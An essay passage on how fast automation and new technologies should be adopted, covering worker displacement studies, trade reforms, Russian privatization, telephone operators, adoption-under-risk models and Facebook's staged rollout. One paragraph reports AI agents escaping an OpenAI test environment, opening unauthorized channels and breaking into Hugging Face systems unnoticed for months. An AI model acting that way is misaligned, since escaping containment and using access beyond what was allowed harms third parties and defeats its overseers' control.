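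Compensating workers instead of slowing automation would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that each worker in an automated occupation would need $19,116 in extra pay, or about three and a half months of average earnings, to do as well as under the slower path in their paper. For the workforce of 1980, the total is roughly $1.1 trillion. Slowing automation hurts each of the other workers only as much as a $4,615 tax would, so a government that charged them this amount would still be about $923 billion short. In 2022 Congress budgeted $551 million for Trade Adjustment Assistance, equivalent to a lump sum of $27.6 billion if the program ran forever.

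As this comparison shows, the United States has never paid on anything like the scale required, but it may be able to. Most of the $1.1 trillion would be transferred between people rather than lost, and a legislature willing to tax automation might also spend more on displaced workers. Lending would be a more direct remedy for workers who can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi reply that a government that borrows on workers' behalf must tax them later to repay the debt, which could push the poorest into default. A loan that workers repay only when their earnings recover would largely avoid that danger.

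Another argument against the tax is that officials would have to decide which machines replace workers and which help them. Beraja and Zorzi admit that this may be difficult for AI. It is easier for equipment with an obvious purpose. Nevada taxes transport companies that use self-driving vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva has considered a tax on automated cashiers. South Korea took the milder step of reducing a tax credit for investment in automation. That may be the best place for other governments to start, since the American tax code appears to favor machines over workers, and ending a subsidy doesn't require a new tax.

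Severance pay combines delay with compensation. Beraja and Zorzi suggest requiring firms that automate to pay the workers they dismiss. This would slow automation by making it more expensive, and employers could identify the recipients without a government office. It would not help workers who keep their jobs at lower pay or those whom firms never hire.

Payments also can't shorten a queue for retraining. If the places are full, a displaced worker with a generous allowance waits as long as one without, and the economy loses the work she would have done. Lehr and Restrepo call this kind of crowding an important further reason for gradualism but leave it out of their calculations. Their estimates of the best tax, and the other three, may therefore be too low for a transition fast enough to fill every training place.

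### Colombia's trade reform

A temporary tax helps only if people believe it is temporary. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow has argued that relief for people who lose from a change weakens their reasons to prepare for it, and slowing the change can do the same. When Lehr and Restrepo let workers choose how hard they try to move, the best tax on automation declines faster, and in some cases becomes a subsidy by 2020 to give workers a reason to leave. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a government will be tempted to break its promise to end the tax, because each new generation of routine workers is stuck once it has chosen its occupation, which renews the case for an extension.

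Colombia faced this problem in 1990, when President César Gaviria opened the country to trade. Effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, fell from around 75 percent to around 25 percent within two years. Imports rose from 10 percent of national output in 1989 to 15 percent in 1993. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the reform raised the welfare of most workers by 2.4 percent but lowered it by 10 to 12 percent for the 3.4 percent of workers in the newly exposed jobs.

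Lehr and Restrepo judge that the reform was too abrupt. Their best path still removes most of the excess protection at once, but it leaves tariffs 6 to 14 percent above their long-run level and then lowers them slowly, with 1 to 5 percent left in 2020. On this path, the exposed workers would have lost one or two points less, and everyone else would have given up 0.1 to 0.2 points. A reform as fast as the real one would have been right only if 20 percent of exposed workers could move each year, so that half of them had left after three and a half years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 3 percent could, so it would take 23 years for half to leave. They had no data that followed the exposed workers, so they inferred this rate from how much wages fell in industries that lost protection.

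Gaviria's government originally planned a gradual reform. It sped up because it feared that firms wouldn't restructure if they doubted that the tariffs would fall, and that a change in the political climate could stop the reform halfway. Lehr and Restrepo report these fears, but they model a government that keeps to its schedule for thirty years. The gain from going slowly was at most two points for 3.4 percent of workers, so even a modest risk of losing the reform and its 2.4 percent gain for nearly everyone else could have justified moving faster.

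## What past shocks show about fast and slow change

Lehr and Restrepo used a model to judge that Colombia opened to trade too fast, because there was no slower opening to compare it with. A direct test would compare two groups of similar towns that go through the same change and reach the same endpoint, one group in three years and the other in fifteen. Researchers would have to follow both groups until well after the slower one had finished, because a slow change delays some of its harm and an early count would miss it.

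Nobody has run this test. The closest case is the privatization of Russian factories in the 1990s, which happened faster in some towns than in other, similar towns. Studies of automation and trade mostly compare places a shock hit hard with places it hit lightly, so they are better evidence about the size of a change than about its speed.

### Privatization and deaths in Russia

After communism fell, governments across eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union privatised state-owned firms, some within two years and others over a decade or more. In the same period, deaths among working-age men rose sharply. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 7 million extra premature deaths in the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia.

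David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee linked the deaths to the speed of privatization in a 2009 paper in *The Lancet*. They compared death rates among working-age men across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. A country counted as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years. Mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in men's death rates, and they thought unemployment was the main reason. They found no clear rise in countries where nearly half the population belonged to a club, union or similar organization.

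Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski objected in the same journal that countries differ in too many ways for such a comparison, and that a pattern among national averages need not hold for individuals. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalyzed the data and found that the association disappeared when they allowed a short delay between privatization and its effect on deaths, or when they accounted for each country's existing trend. They found no such association across Russia's regions either.

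The point about trends is serious because male death rates in Russia were already rising before the factories were privatized. They fell in the mid-1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol, but were climbing again by the end of the decade. They then rose from 1,113 premature deaths per 100,000 men in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. If death rates were already rising in a country that happened to privatize quickly, this would produce the correlation even if privatization had no effect on mortality.

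Azarova and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the *Lancet* paper, answered by comparing towns within Russia. They chose towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people where a single enterprise dominated employment. The enterprise often supplied housing, health care and day care as well as jobs, so its sale could change almost everything about life in the town. The researchers called a town fast if its enterprise transferred at least 90 percent of its shares to private owners within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998, and slow if it never transferred as much as half in two years. They paired ten fast towns with ten slow ones that had been similar on eight measures, including income, pollution, health services and earlier mortality.

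Official records did not link deaths to people's jobs and habits, so interviewers visited nearly 14,000 households in 2014 and 2015 to ask about parents, siblings and partners. The main analysis covers 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, Azarova and colleagues found that men in the fast towns had a 17 percent higher death rate than men in the slow towns, with a margin of error from 5 to 31 percent. About 9.3 percent of men in the slow towns died in those seven years, so the gap is roughly 16 more deaths per thousand men. The estimate for women was the same size but too imprecise to rule out chance.

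The result is more believable because mortality in the two groups of towns did not differ during 1985–1991, nor did it differ among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s elsewhere. The political scientist Daniel Treisman blames the mortality crisis mainly on cheap vodka, but a nationwide fall in vodka prices can't explain the gap between the two groups unless prices fell further where factories were sold quickly. Nobody has vodka prices for individual towns.

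Although the study covered 12,086 men, its effective sample is smaller because speed varied among only twenty towns. When the researchers allowed for other differences between towns, the margin of error widened to between 1 and 36 percent. They also relied on people's memories of events two decades earlier. Speed can have caused only part of the crisis. Even if all of Russia had privatized fast, and going slowly would have removed the 17 percent gap, male mortality would still have risen by about 44 percent from 1990 to 1994 with slow privatization.

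The larger problem for a test of speed is that the towns may not have reached the same endpoint. An enterprise counts as slow if it sold 20 percent of its shares every year until none were left, but also if it sold 45 percent and then stopped. In the second case the state still owned most of the factory, and men there may have lived longer because less had changed. Between 1999 and 2006, mortality was still 18 percent higher in the fast towns than in the slow ones. If going slowly had only postponed the deaths, the slow towns should have been catching up by then. The persistent gap is consistent with haste doing lasting damage, but also with many slow towns never finishing the sale.

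### Telephone operators

Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 this was among the most common jobs for American women. By 1940, AT&T had installed equipment that let callers dial for themselves across more than half of the network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched to dialing before 1940. A city of this size usually switched all at once, but similar cities switched years apart. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

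This compares dates rather than speeds, since every switch was abrupt. But it is unusually good evidence of what happens when a common job disappears from a town almost overnight. It also separates two groups that totals combine: incumbents, who hold a job when the change arrives, and later cohorts, who reach working age afterward and would have taken such jobs.

The incumbent operators were hard to track because most of these women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhood, and checked whether operators did worse relative to these neighbors in cities that switched than in cities that did not.

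| Age at first census | Still operators ten years later without the switch | Effect of the switch on still being an operator | Effect of the switch on having any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | about 17% | −5 points | −4 points |
| 21–25 | about 25% | −7 points | −3 points (could be chance) |
| 26 and over | about 40% | −14 points | −7 points |

Older operators lost the most. About half of those whom the switch pushed out of the occupation were not working ten years later. Women of all ages who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than before, while operators in other cities were in occupations that paid 8 percent more. In a government survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were back with the telephone company a year later, and 33 had jobs in other industries, often at lower pay after a spell of unemployment. The other 27 were in neither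 group.

Later cohorts fared much better. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent after the switch, which removed nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Yet the employment rate of that group did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, at lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that the group's wages fell overall. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had barely employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers needed fewer workers.

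So even an instant change did little measurable harm to women who had not yet entered the job. If speed matters, it matters mainly for incumbents, and the first column of the table suggests how much extra time would have helped them. Even without the change, only about a quarter of operators would still have been in the job ten years later, which is equivalent to 13 percent leaving each year. With ten years' notice and no new permanent staff, AT&T could therefore have shed about three-quarters of its operators without dismissing anyone, though it would have needed temporary workers to keep each switchboard fully staffed until its last day. Among women over 25, only about three-fifths would have left in that time.

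The slow national rollout probably helped too. The number of operators in the telephone industry fell only from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940, so a woman who lost her job in one city could look for the same work in another. Incumbent operators became more likely to move away after their city switched. If AT&T had converted the whole country in one year, they could not have found the same work elsewhere, but there is no country we can use to check this.

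### Places that lost their factories

Chinese exports of manufactured goods surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that American regions specializing in the same goods lost factory jobs and did not gain enough other jobs to replace them. This surprised many economists, who had expected workers to move to other industries or regions.

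*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to 2019, using records that follow individual workers. The table compares local labor markets whose exposure to Chinese imports differed by one standard deviation, a substantial but not extreme difference.

| Effect of greater exposure since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as % of working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
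| Other jobs, as % of working-age population in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job, in points | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the harder-hit places had more than replaced their lost factory jobs, but a smaller share of their adults were working because their population had grown faster than that of other places. Import growth had slowed sharply after 2007, so most of the recovery came years after the shock was over.

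The recovery mostly helped people other than those who had lost out. The new jobs were largely in schools, health care, shops and restaurants, and went to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 became less likely to take a job elsewhere, contrary to standard theory. Autor and colleagues describe them as aging in place, without fully recovering their earnings. Their employment rate had nearly caught up by 2019, but those who started in low-paid factory work were less likely to have reached a well-paid job.

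Factory employment in these places also fell because young men without college degrees stopped taking factory jobs, which shrank manufacturing more than existing workers leaving did. The same may be happening in American office work today.

Brazil's experience after it cut its tariffs in the early 1990s was worse in one respect, because the regional losses grew over time. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found that the effect on regional earnings after 20 years was three times the effect after 10. According to an earlier draft, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, the losses grew for more than a decade and leveled off only in the late 2000s. Economists had expected them to fade as workers left the harder-hit regions, but the working-age population there did not shrink in response to the losses. Many people in these regions had no work in the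 medium term, and many later found informal jobs, which lack the legal protections of registered employment.

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the growing losses partly to the slow movement of capital. A factory owner who faces new competition usually keeps the building but stops replacing machines and makes the next investment in another region. Each closure then makes the area less attractive to suppliers and other employers.

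The queue in Levy Yeyati's model eventually clears once displacement slows. But in the affected Brazilian regions, the ability to employ people kept shrinking long after tariffs had stopped falling. Spreading the tariff cuts over five more years would have been a small change compared with an adjustment that took two decades. It might also have done little to help, because investors look ahead and can leave as soon as a government announces the cuts.

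Neither the American nor the Brazilian study isolates speed. The cuts and the imports came to all regions in roughly the same years, so a region with larger total losses also had faster losses. Other conditions clearly mattered too. Germany and Switzerland, whose exports to China grew strongly, lost fewer manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition than the United States and Britain did.

### Waiting for the next generation

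In both the telephone and the China studies, new people did most of the adjusting. How much the adjustment has to wait for new people depends on the technology. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the decades after 1900, when factories took up electricity and assembly lines, with those after 1980, and finds evidence that American workers adjusted faster to the new manufacturing technology than to computers.

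Employment in occupations that used the new manufacturing technology grew quickly between 1900 and 1920. Men over 30 moved into these occupations too, and younger men's response was only 21 percent larger. In the computer era, pay in the most affected occupations jumped during the 1980s, but employment in them did not start growing faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Younger men's response in this era was more than twice that of men over 30, who barely moved into these occupations.

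Pay rose before employment did, so employers must have wanted these workers long before they could get them. This fits the explanation that few existing jobs taught the necessary skills. If computers had just spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly. But the comparison covers only two periods, and other differences between 1900 and 1980 could also explain the contrast between them. Adão and colleagues also measure skills imperfectly, because they apply modern descriptions of occupations to the jobs of 1900.

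A transition of this kind can move no faster than people enter and leave the workforce. In their model, workers leave at a constant rate of one in 36 a year and newcomers take their places, so after *t* years the share of the workforce that arrived since the change began is

$$n(t) = 1 - e^{-t/36}$$

Newcomers take 25 years to make up half the workforce. They would make up 33 percent of it after the 14.6 years of Levy Yeyati's slow path, and 12 percent after the 4.4 years of his fast path. Even the slow path is therefore fast compared with workforce turnover, since two-thirds of the people working at the start would still be working when it was nearly over.

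When an economy adjusts to a technology mainly through new cohorts entering the workforce, the change can harm older workers less visibly, without layoffs. They stay in occupations whose pay falls behind, and the gains come late and go mainly to the young. In the version of the model that fits the computer era, people already working in 1980 could expect to miss about half of the total adjustment. Adão and colleagues also find that a new technology raises welfare less when fewer existing jobs teach the skills it needs. If older workers could switch moderately easily, the loss from the slow transition would be a third smaller.

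Adão and colleagues are unsure which pattern AI will follow. Current language models may be easy to use with the skills people already have, which would favor quick adjustment, but the researchers think more advanced uses could require skills that few people have. Both possibilities concern work that AI makes more valuable. People whose work AI replaces may have to leave their occupations whether or not they can learn the new skills.

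### The handloom weavers

British industrialization is the classic example of a slow change that did great harm. In "Engels' Pause" (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Wages then grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century.

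Sixty years is longer than a working life, so most people who started work in 1780 never saw the recovery. Allen attributes the pause mainly to a shortage of capital, and very little to workers who couldn't move in time. The new machines and cities required a lot of capital, so a growing share of income went to profits until savings caught up. If machines had spread more slowly, demand for capital might have been lower, but so might the output from which people could save. The size of the pause is also uncertain. Gregory Clark's wage series shows more growth than the one Allen used. Britain's population roughly doubled in this period, which would have held wages down even without machines.

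Handloom cotton weavers suffered far more than the average worker. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early models worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. By the usual estimates, the number of handloom weavers grew from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still that high in 1830. Meanwhile, their weekly earnings in Bolton fell from around 25 shillings in 1805 to less than 10 by 1820.

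Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before power looms were common. Plain weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, so newcomers kept entering the trade even as pay fell. Time helped people who would once have become telephone operators, because they could see that the job was gone and chose other work. The warning is weaker when a trade declines slowly. Slow change protects existing workers only if newcomers stop entering the trade early, which did not happen in weaving.

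Between 1830 and 1850, the number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 to 43,000. If nobody had joined the trade after 1830 and one in 36 weavers had left each year, as in Adão and colleagues' model, about 138,000 would have remained in 1850. The trade therefore shrank much faster than it would have through retirement alone. Pay fell for twenty-five years before the two decades of rapid job loss, so measuring the decline from Cartwright's patent makes the job loss look slower than it was.

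### Speed or size

Most of the evidence on trade shocks comes from fitting a straight line. In its simplest form, the line is

$$\Delta Y_i = \mu + \beta\,\Delta P_i$$

where Δ*Y*ᵢ is the change in employment in place *i* and Δ*P*ᵢ is the growth in competing imports there. The number β gives the harm from each additional unit of imports. It is the same for a place that has had little competition and for one that is already struggling. The term μ absorbs whatever happened to every place alike, so the method measures only how much worse the harder-hit places did.

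A straight line can't show the kind of harm that Levy Yeyati's model predicts. Suppose each of two towns can place 100 displaced workers a year. One loses 80 jobs a year for five years, and everybody finds work. The other loses twice as many, 160 a year, and after five years 300 people are waiting for work. A line through the two towns would show three more people waiting for every four additional jobs lost, but not the limit of 100 placements a year that caused the waiting.

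Researchers could look for such a limit by comparing places that lost the same share of jobs over different numbers of years. The data may already allow this, since Autor and colleagues report that Chinese competition reached different American industries at quite different times. If places that lost those jobs over three years did worse than places that lost the same share over ten, that would be evidence that speed itself matters.

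Levy Yeyati's assumptions make the slow recovery in the United States hard to explain. Even where exposure was three standard deviations higher, the additional factory jobs lost each year between 2000 and 2010 equaled only about 0.24 percent of the working-age population. The capacity in his main example is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, more than ten times as much, so there should have been hardly any queue. Capacity may be far smaller for people without degrees in factory towns than for the country as a whole, in which case speed does more harm than his model implies. Alternatively, the loss of factory jobs may have shrunk the rest of the local economy, as in Brazil, and the damage came from the size of the loss. Spreading the same loss over twenty years would then have helped much less.

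The studies also can't show what would happen in a fast AI transition. Neither dial telephones nor Chinese imports displaced as much as 1 percent of American workers in a year. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, displacement peaks at 8.75 percent. A displaced telephone operator could become a typist because most employers around her were not automating at the same time.

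## Time to learn and to make rules before a technology is entrenched

Telephone operators lost their jobs because dial telephones worked as AT&T intended. Other technologies do harm that hardly anyone foresees, as asbestos did in buildings. Slow adoption can give people time to notice such harm and stop. For example, the landowner who clears one holding a year can see the soil eroding on the first few fields before clearing the rest. This is a reason to care about speed even if every displaced worker finds a new job at once.

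### Why correction comes late

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that machines change first and the laws and customs around them change later, so for a time the two don't fit. His main example was industrial accidents. By about 1870, factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but an injured worker still had to sue under rules that judges had developed for small workshops, and often lost. Most states didn't guarantee compensation until after 1910.

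David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people don't simply act sooner. While a technology is new, they could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Later generations knew about crashes and exhaust fumes, but by then they had built their towns around driving.

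Lawyers call the tendency of technology to move faster than law the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislation, regulation and court cases are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under none. Privacy is an example in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Legislators write a privacy rule for existing technology, and companies soon collect data in ways the rule's wording doesn't cover.

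It is hard to show that lawmaking is getting slower, but it can fall further behind technology even at its old pace. Suppose a legislature needs four years to pass a law once a technology has reached 10 percent of its final adoption. In Levy Yeyati's model, adoption will have reached 27 percent on the slow path and 86 percent on the fast path by the time the law passes. On the fast path, the law will therefore have to change the habits of most of the people who will ever use the technology.

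People can also use the pacing problem as an excuse for having no rules. Steam-age industrialists argued that innovation was too fast for safety rules to keep up, according to historical work that Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) cite in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

### A slow start and a faster finish

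One way to deal with Collingridge's dilemma is to start small and expand as the risks become clearer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how fast to expand. In their model, every industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after teachers found that chatbots harmed learning.

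Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. Let μ₀ be the initial probability that the technology is disastrous, and λ (lambda) the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if so. After *t* quiet years, the probability is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a λ of 5 percent and an initial disaster probability of 20 percent. They use twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts in order to include lesser disasters. The probability falls to 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and to 3 percent after forty.

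An industry should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. In their example, this condition is

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

*Q*_N and *Q*_O are the industry's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *g*_N and *g*_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve. η (eta) is the chance that the industry can't switch back, which they set at 50 percent. ρ (rho) is the discount rate, and δ (delta) is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output. The first term in the brackets is the value of the old output the industry could no longer return to. The second is the damage beyond what the new technology produces, added up over all future years.

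As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows, so more industries should switch, starting with the least dangerous. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table applies the condition to two new technologies, which improve by 2.6 and 3.8 percent a year.

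| Years without a disaster | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-improving technology should start earlier, in year 9 instead of year 18, because it overtakes the old one sooner. But it should then spread more slowly and finish about sixteen years later.

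The main reason is that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. When an industry gets stuck, its annual loss grows at the rate *g*_N. If the loss starts at $1 a year, its present value is 1/(ρ − *g*_N), or $71 for the slower technology and $500 for the faster one. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the technology's total benefit when growth is fast, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future.

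This result holds only if damage exceeds what the new technology produces, grows as the technology improves and is sometimes irreversible. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The discount rate matters just as much in their example. If it is 6 percent instead of 4, then under their condition the faster technology reaches every industry after about 24 years and the slower one after 31, so the result no longer holds. Their 4 percent rate is only 0.2 percentage points above the faster technology's growth rate, which gives distant damage a very large weight.

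Taken literally, the example implies that every industry should keep using the old technology for at least nine years, partly because it assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one. That is not true of AI in programming. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the real values are very uncertain. The exact numbers affect the dates in the table more than they affect the finding that adoption should start slowly and then accelerate.

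Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. Flooding social media with disinformation could be profitable for platforms but disastrous for democracy, so platforms might be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last. A single tax on all users can delay adoption but can't change this order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk is known to be low, and letting the others choose when to adopt it.

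### What a trial has to find

A simpler example shows how good the learning has to be. Suppose full adoption of a technology yields benefits of 10 a year but has a 5 percent chance of also doing irreversible harm of 500, after subtracting any later benefits. The harm is proportional to adoption, so 10 percent adoption would do harm of 50.

A government could hold adoption at 10 percent for two years. This forgoes nine-tenths of the benefits, or 18 in total. If the trial reveals that the technology is harmful, the government stops there and prevents harm of 450. The technology has only a 5 percent chance of being harmful, so a trial certain to detect the harm would reduce the expected harm by 22.5. A trial that detects the harm half the time would reduce it by only 11.25, which is less than the 18 in forgone benefits. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of detecting the harm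 is above 18/22.5, or 80 percent.

In general, the chance of detection *d* has to satisfy

$$d > \frac{T B}{p H}$$

where *T* is the length of the trial in years, *B* the yearly benefit of full adoption, *p* the probability of harm and *H* its size. The share of people in the trial drops out, because a smaller trial gives up more benefit but prevents more harm in the same proportion. Its length matters a great deal. A one-year trial would need only a 40 percent chance of detection, while a three-year trial couldn't pay for itself even if it were certain to find the problem. If the probability of harm were 20 percent instead of 5, the two-year trial would need to catch it only one time in five.

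### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and shows that the case for delay depends on this assumption, because if people can discover harms only through use, delaying adoption also delays that discovery.

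His model has two periods. In each, full adoption yields a benefit *b*, but with probability *p* the technology is harmful and also does damage *h*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, so a tenth of full adoption gives a 10 percent chance and full adoption makes discovery certain. If adoption is reversible, the government can simply stop after discovering harm. It should then adopt fully at the start whenever

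$$p < \frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{h + \beta b}$$

where β (beta) is the value today of a dollar in the second period. Let *b* be 10, *h* be 40 and β be 0.9. A government that could learn nothing should adopt only if it thinks the probability of harm is below 25 percent. A government that learns from use should adopt fully at any probability up to 39 percent. At 35 percent, for instance, it expects to lose 4 in the first period, but it has a 65 percent chance of finding out that the technology is safe and gaining 10 in the second. That chance is worth 5.85 today, which more than covers the loss.

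When a government can't reverse adoption even after discovering harm, the best policy is often partial adoption. With the same numbers, a government that puts the probability of harm at 20 percent should begin at 69 percent adoption instead of adopting fully. If it puts the probability at 27 percent, it should begin at 45 percent adoption, although without the chance to learn it should not adopt at all. So learning by use leads optimistic governments to adopt less at first and can lead moderately pessimistic ones to adopt more.

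Gans's assumption leaves almost no case for the two-year trial. If a trial with 10 percent adoption has only a 10 percent chance of revealing the harm, that is far below the 80 percent it needs. The best trial would have 90 percent adoption, and its expected gain over full adoption would be only 0.25.

Whether we need wide adoption to discover a harm depends on the kind of harm. If a product injures one user in ten thousand, a trial with a million users will produce about a hundred injuries, and extending it to ten million adds little information. Other harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. A school may not change how it teaches when a few students have chatbots, but it may have to abandon homework essays when every student has one. Gans gives education and social media as cases where researchers can identify the direct effects in a laboratory but not how people will change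 their behavior in response.

Going back is also hard in these cases, because by then people have changed their habits and institutions. Gans's argument for speed is therefore strongest for harms that appear only at large scale but are still easy to undo, such as a fault in an online service that its owner can switch off. He recognizes the problem of entrenchment and suggests funding several designs for AI, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs drove the choice of reactor design and later made it harder to change course.

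Laboratory tests aren't always safe either. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Torreggiani and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the agents had first opened unauthorized channels in May. The company noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

### Facebook's first colleges

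Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and opened to other American colleges in stages before admitting the general public in 2006. This staged rollout made a good, though unintended, safety trial, because for a while only students at some colleges had access.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates on which colleges gained access with data on students' mental health. They compared the change at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges that were still waiting. In its simplest form, the estimate is

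$$\text{effect} = (E_1 - E_0) - (W_1 - W_0)$$

where *E* is the share of students with depression at the early colleges, *W* is the share at the waiting colleges, and 0 and 1 mark the years before and after the early colleges gained access. If depression rose from 20 to 24 percent at the early colleges and from 20 to 22 percent at the others, the estimate would be two percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected students everywhere, such as a recession.

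Todesco (2022) reports in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* that researchers found Facebook's arrival led to a 9 percent increase in depression and a 12 percent increase in generalized anxiety disorder. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The likely cause was students comparing themselves unfavorably with others.

As with Russian privatization, an existing trend could explain part of the result. The first colleges to get Facebook were unusually selective, and their students' mental health may already have been worsening faster than other students'. Even so, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes the study as one of the few in this field whose design may reveal cause and effect.

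The colleges could have provided this evidence by about 2006, but Braghieri and colleagues did not circulate their first draft, which they described as the first evidence of its kind, until August 2021. The share of American adults using social media grew from 5 percent in 2005 to 79 percent in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*. Torreggiani and colleagues write that documents now emerging in court indicate that social media companies knew about harm to young people. Juries did not return landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026.

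So a trial helps only if it reveals the harm, someone outside the company looks at the evidence in time, and someone with authority acts on it. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all three succeed is only 73 percent, which is too low for the two-year trial to be worthwhile. With Facebook, the chance that anyone would look within two years was evidently much lower than 90 percent.

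Staging still had a benefit that a faster release would have lost. Once every college had Facebook, researchers could no longer make this comparison, because no similar group of students was without it. ChatGPT reached almost every country within days, so researchers have no such comparison group for its first users. But a staged release tests only the version that people are using at the time. Students in 2005 used a website on a computer, so the results are much weaker evidence about teenagers with smartphones and feeds that an algorithm selects. AI models change faster still, and a two-year trial of one might end long after its developer had replaced it.

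### Software flaws in 2026

Finding a problem early doesn't help much if people can't fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about fifty partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that security was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

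Anthropic publishes a running count for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The full backlog is larger, because Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

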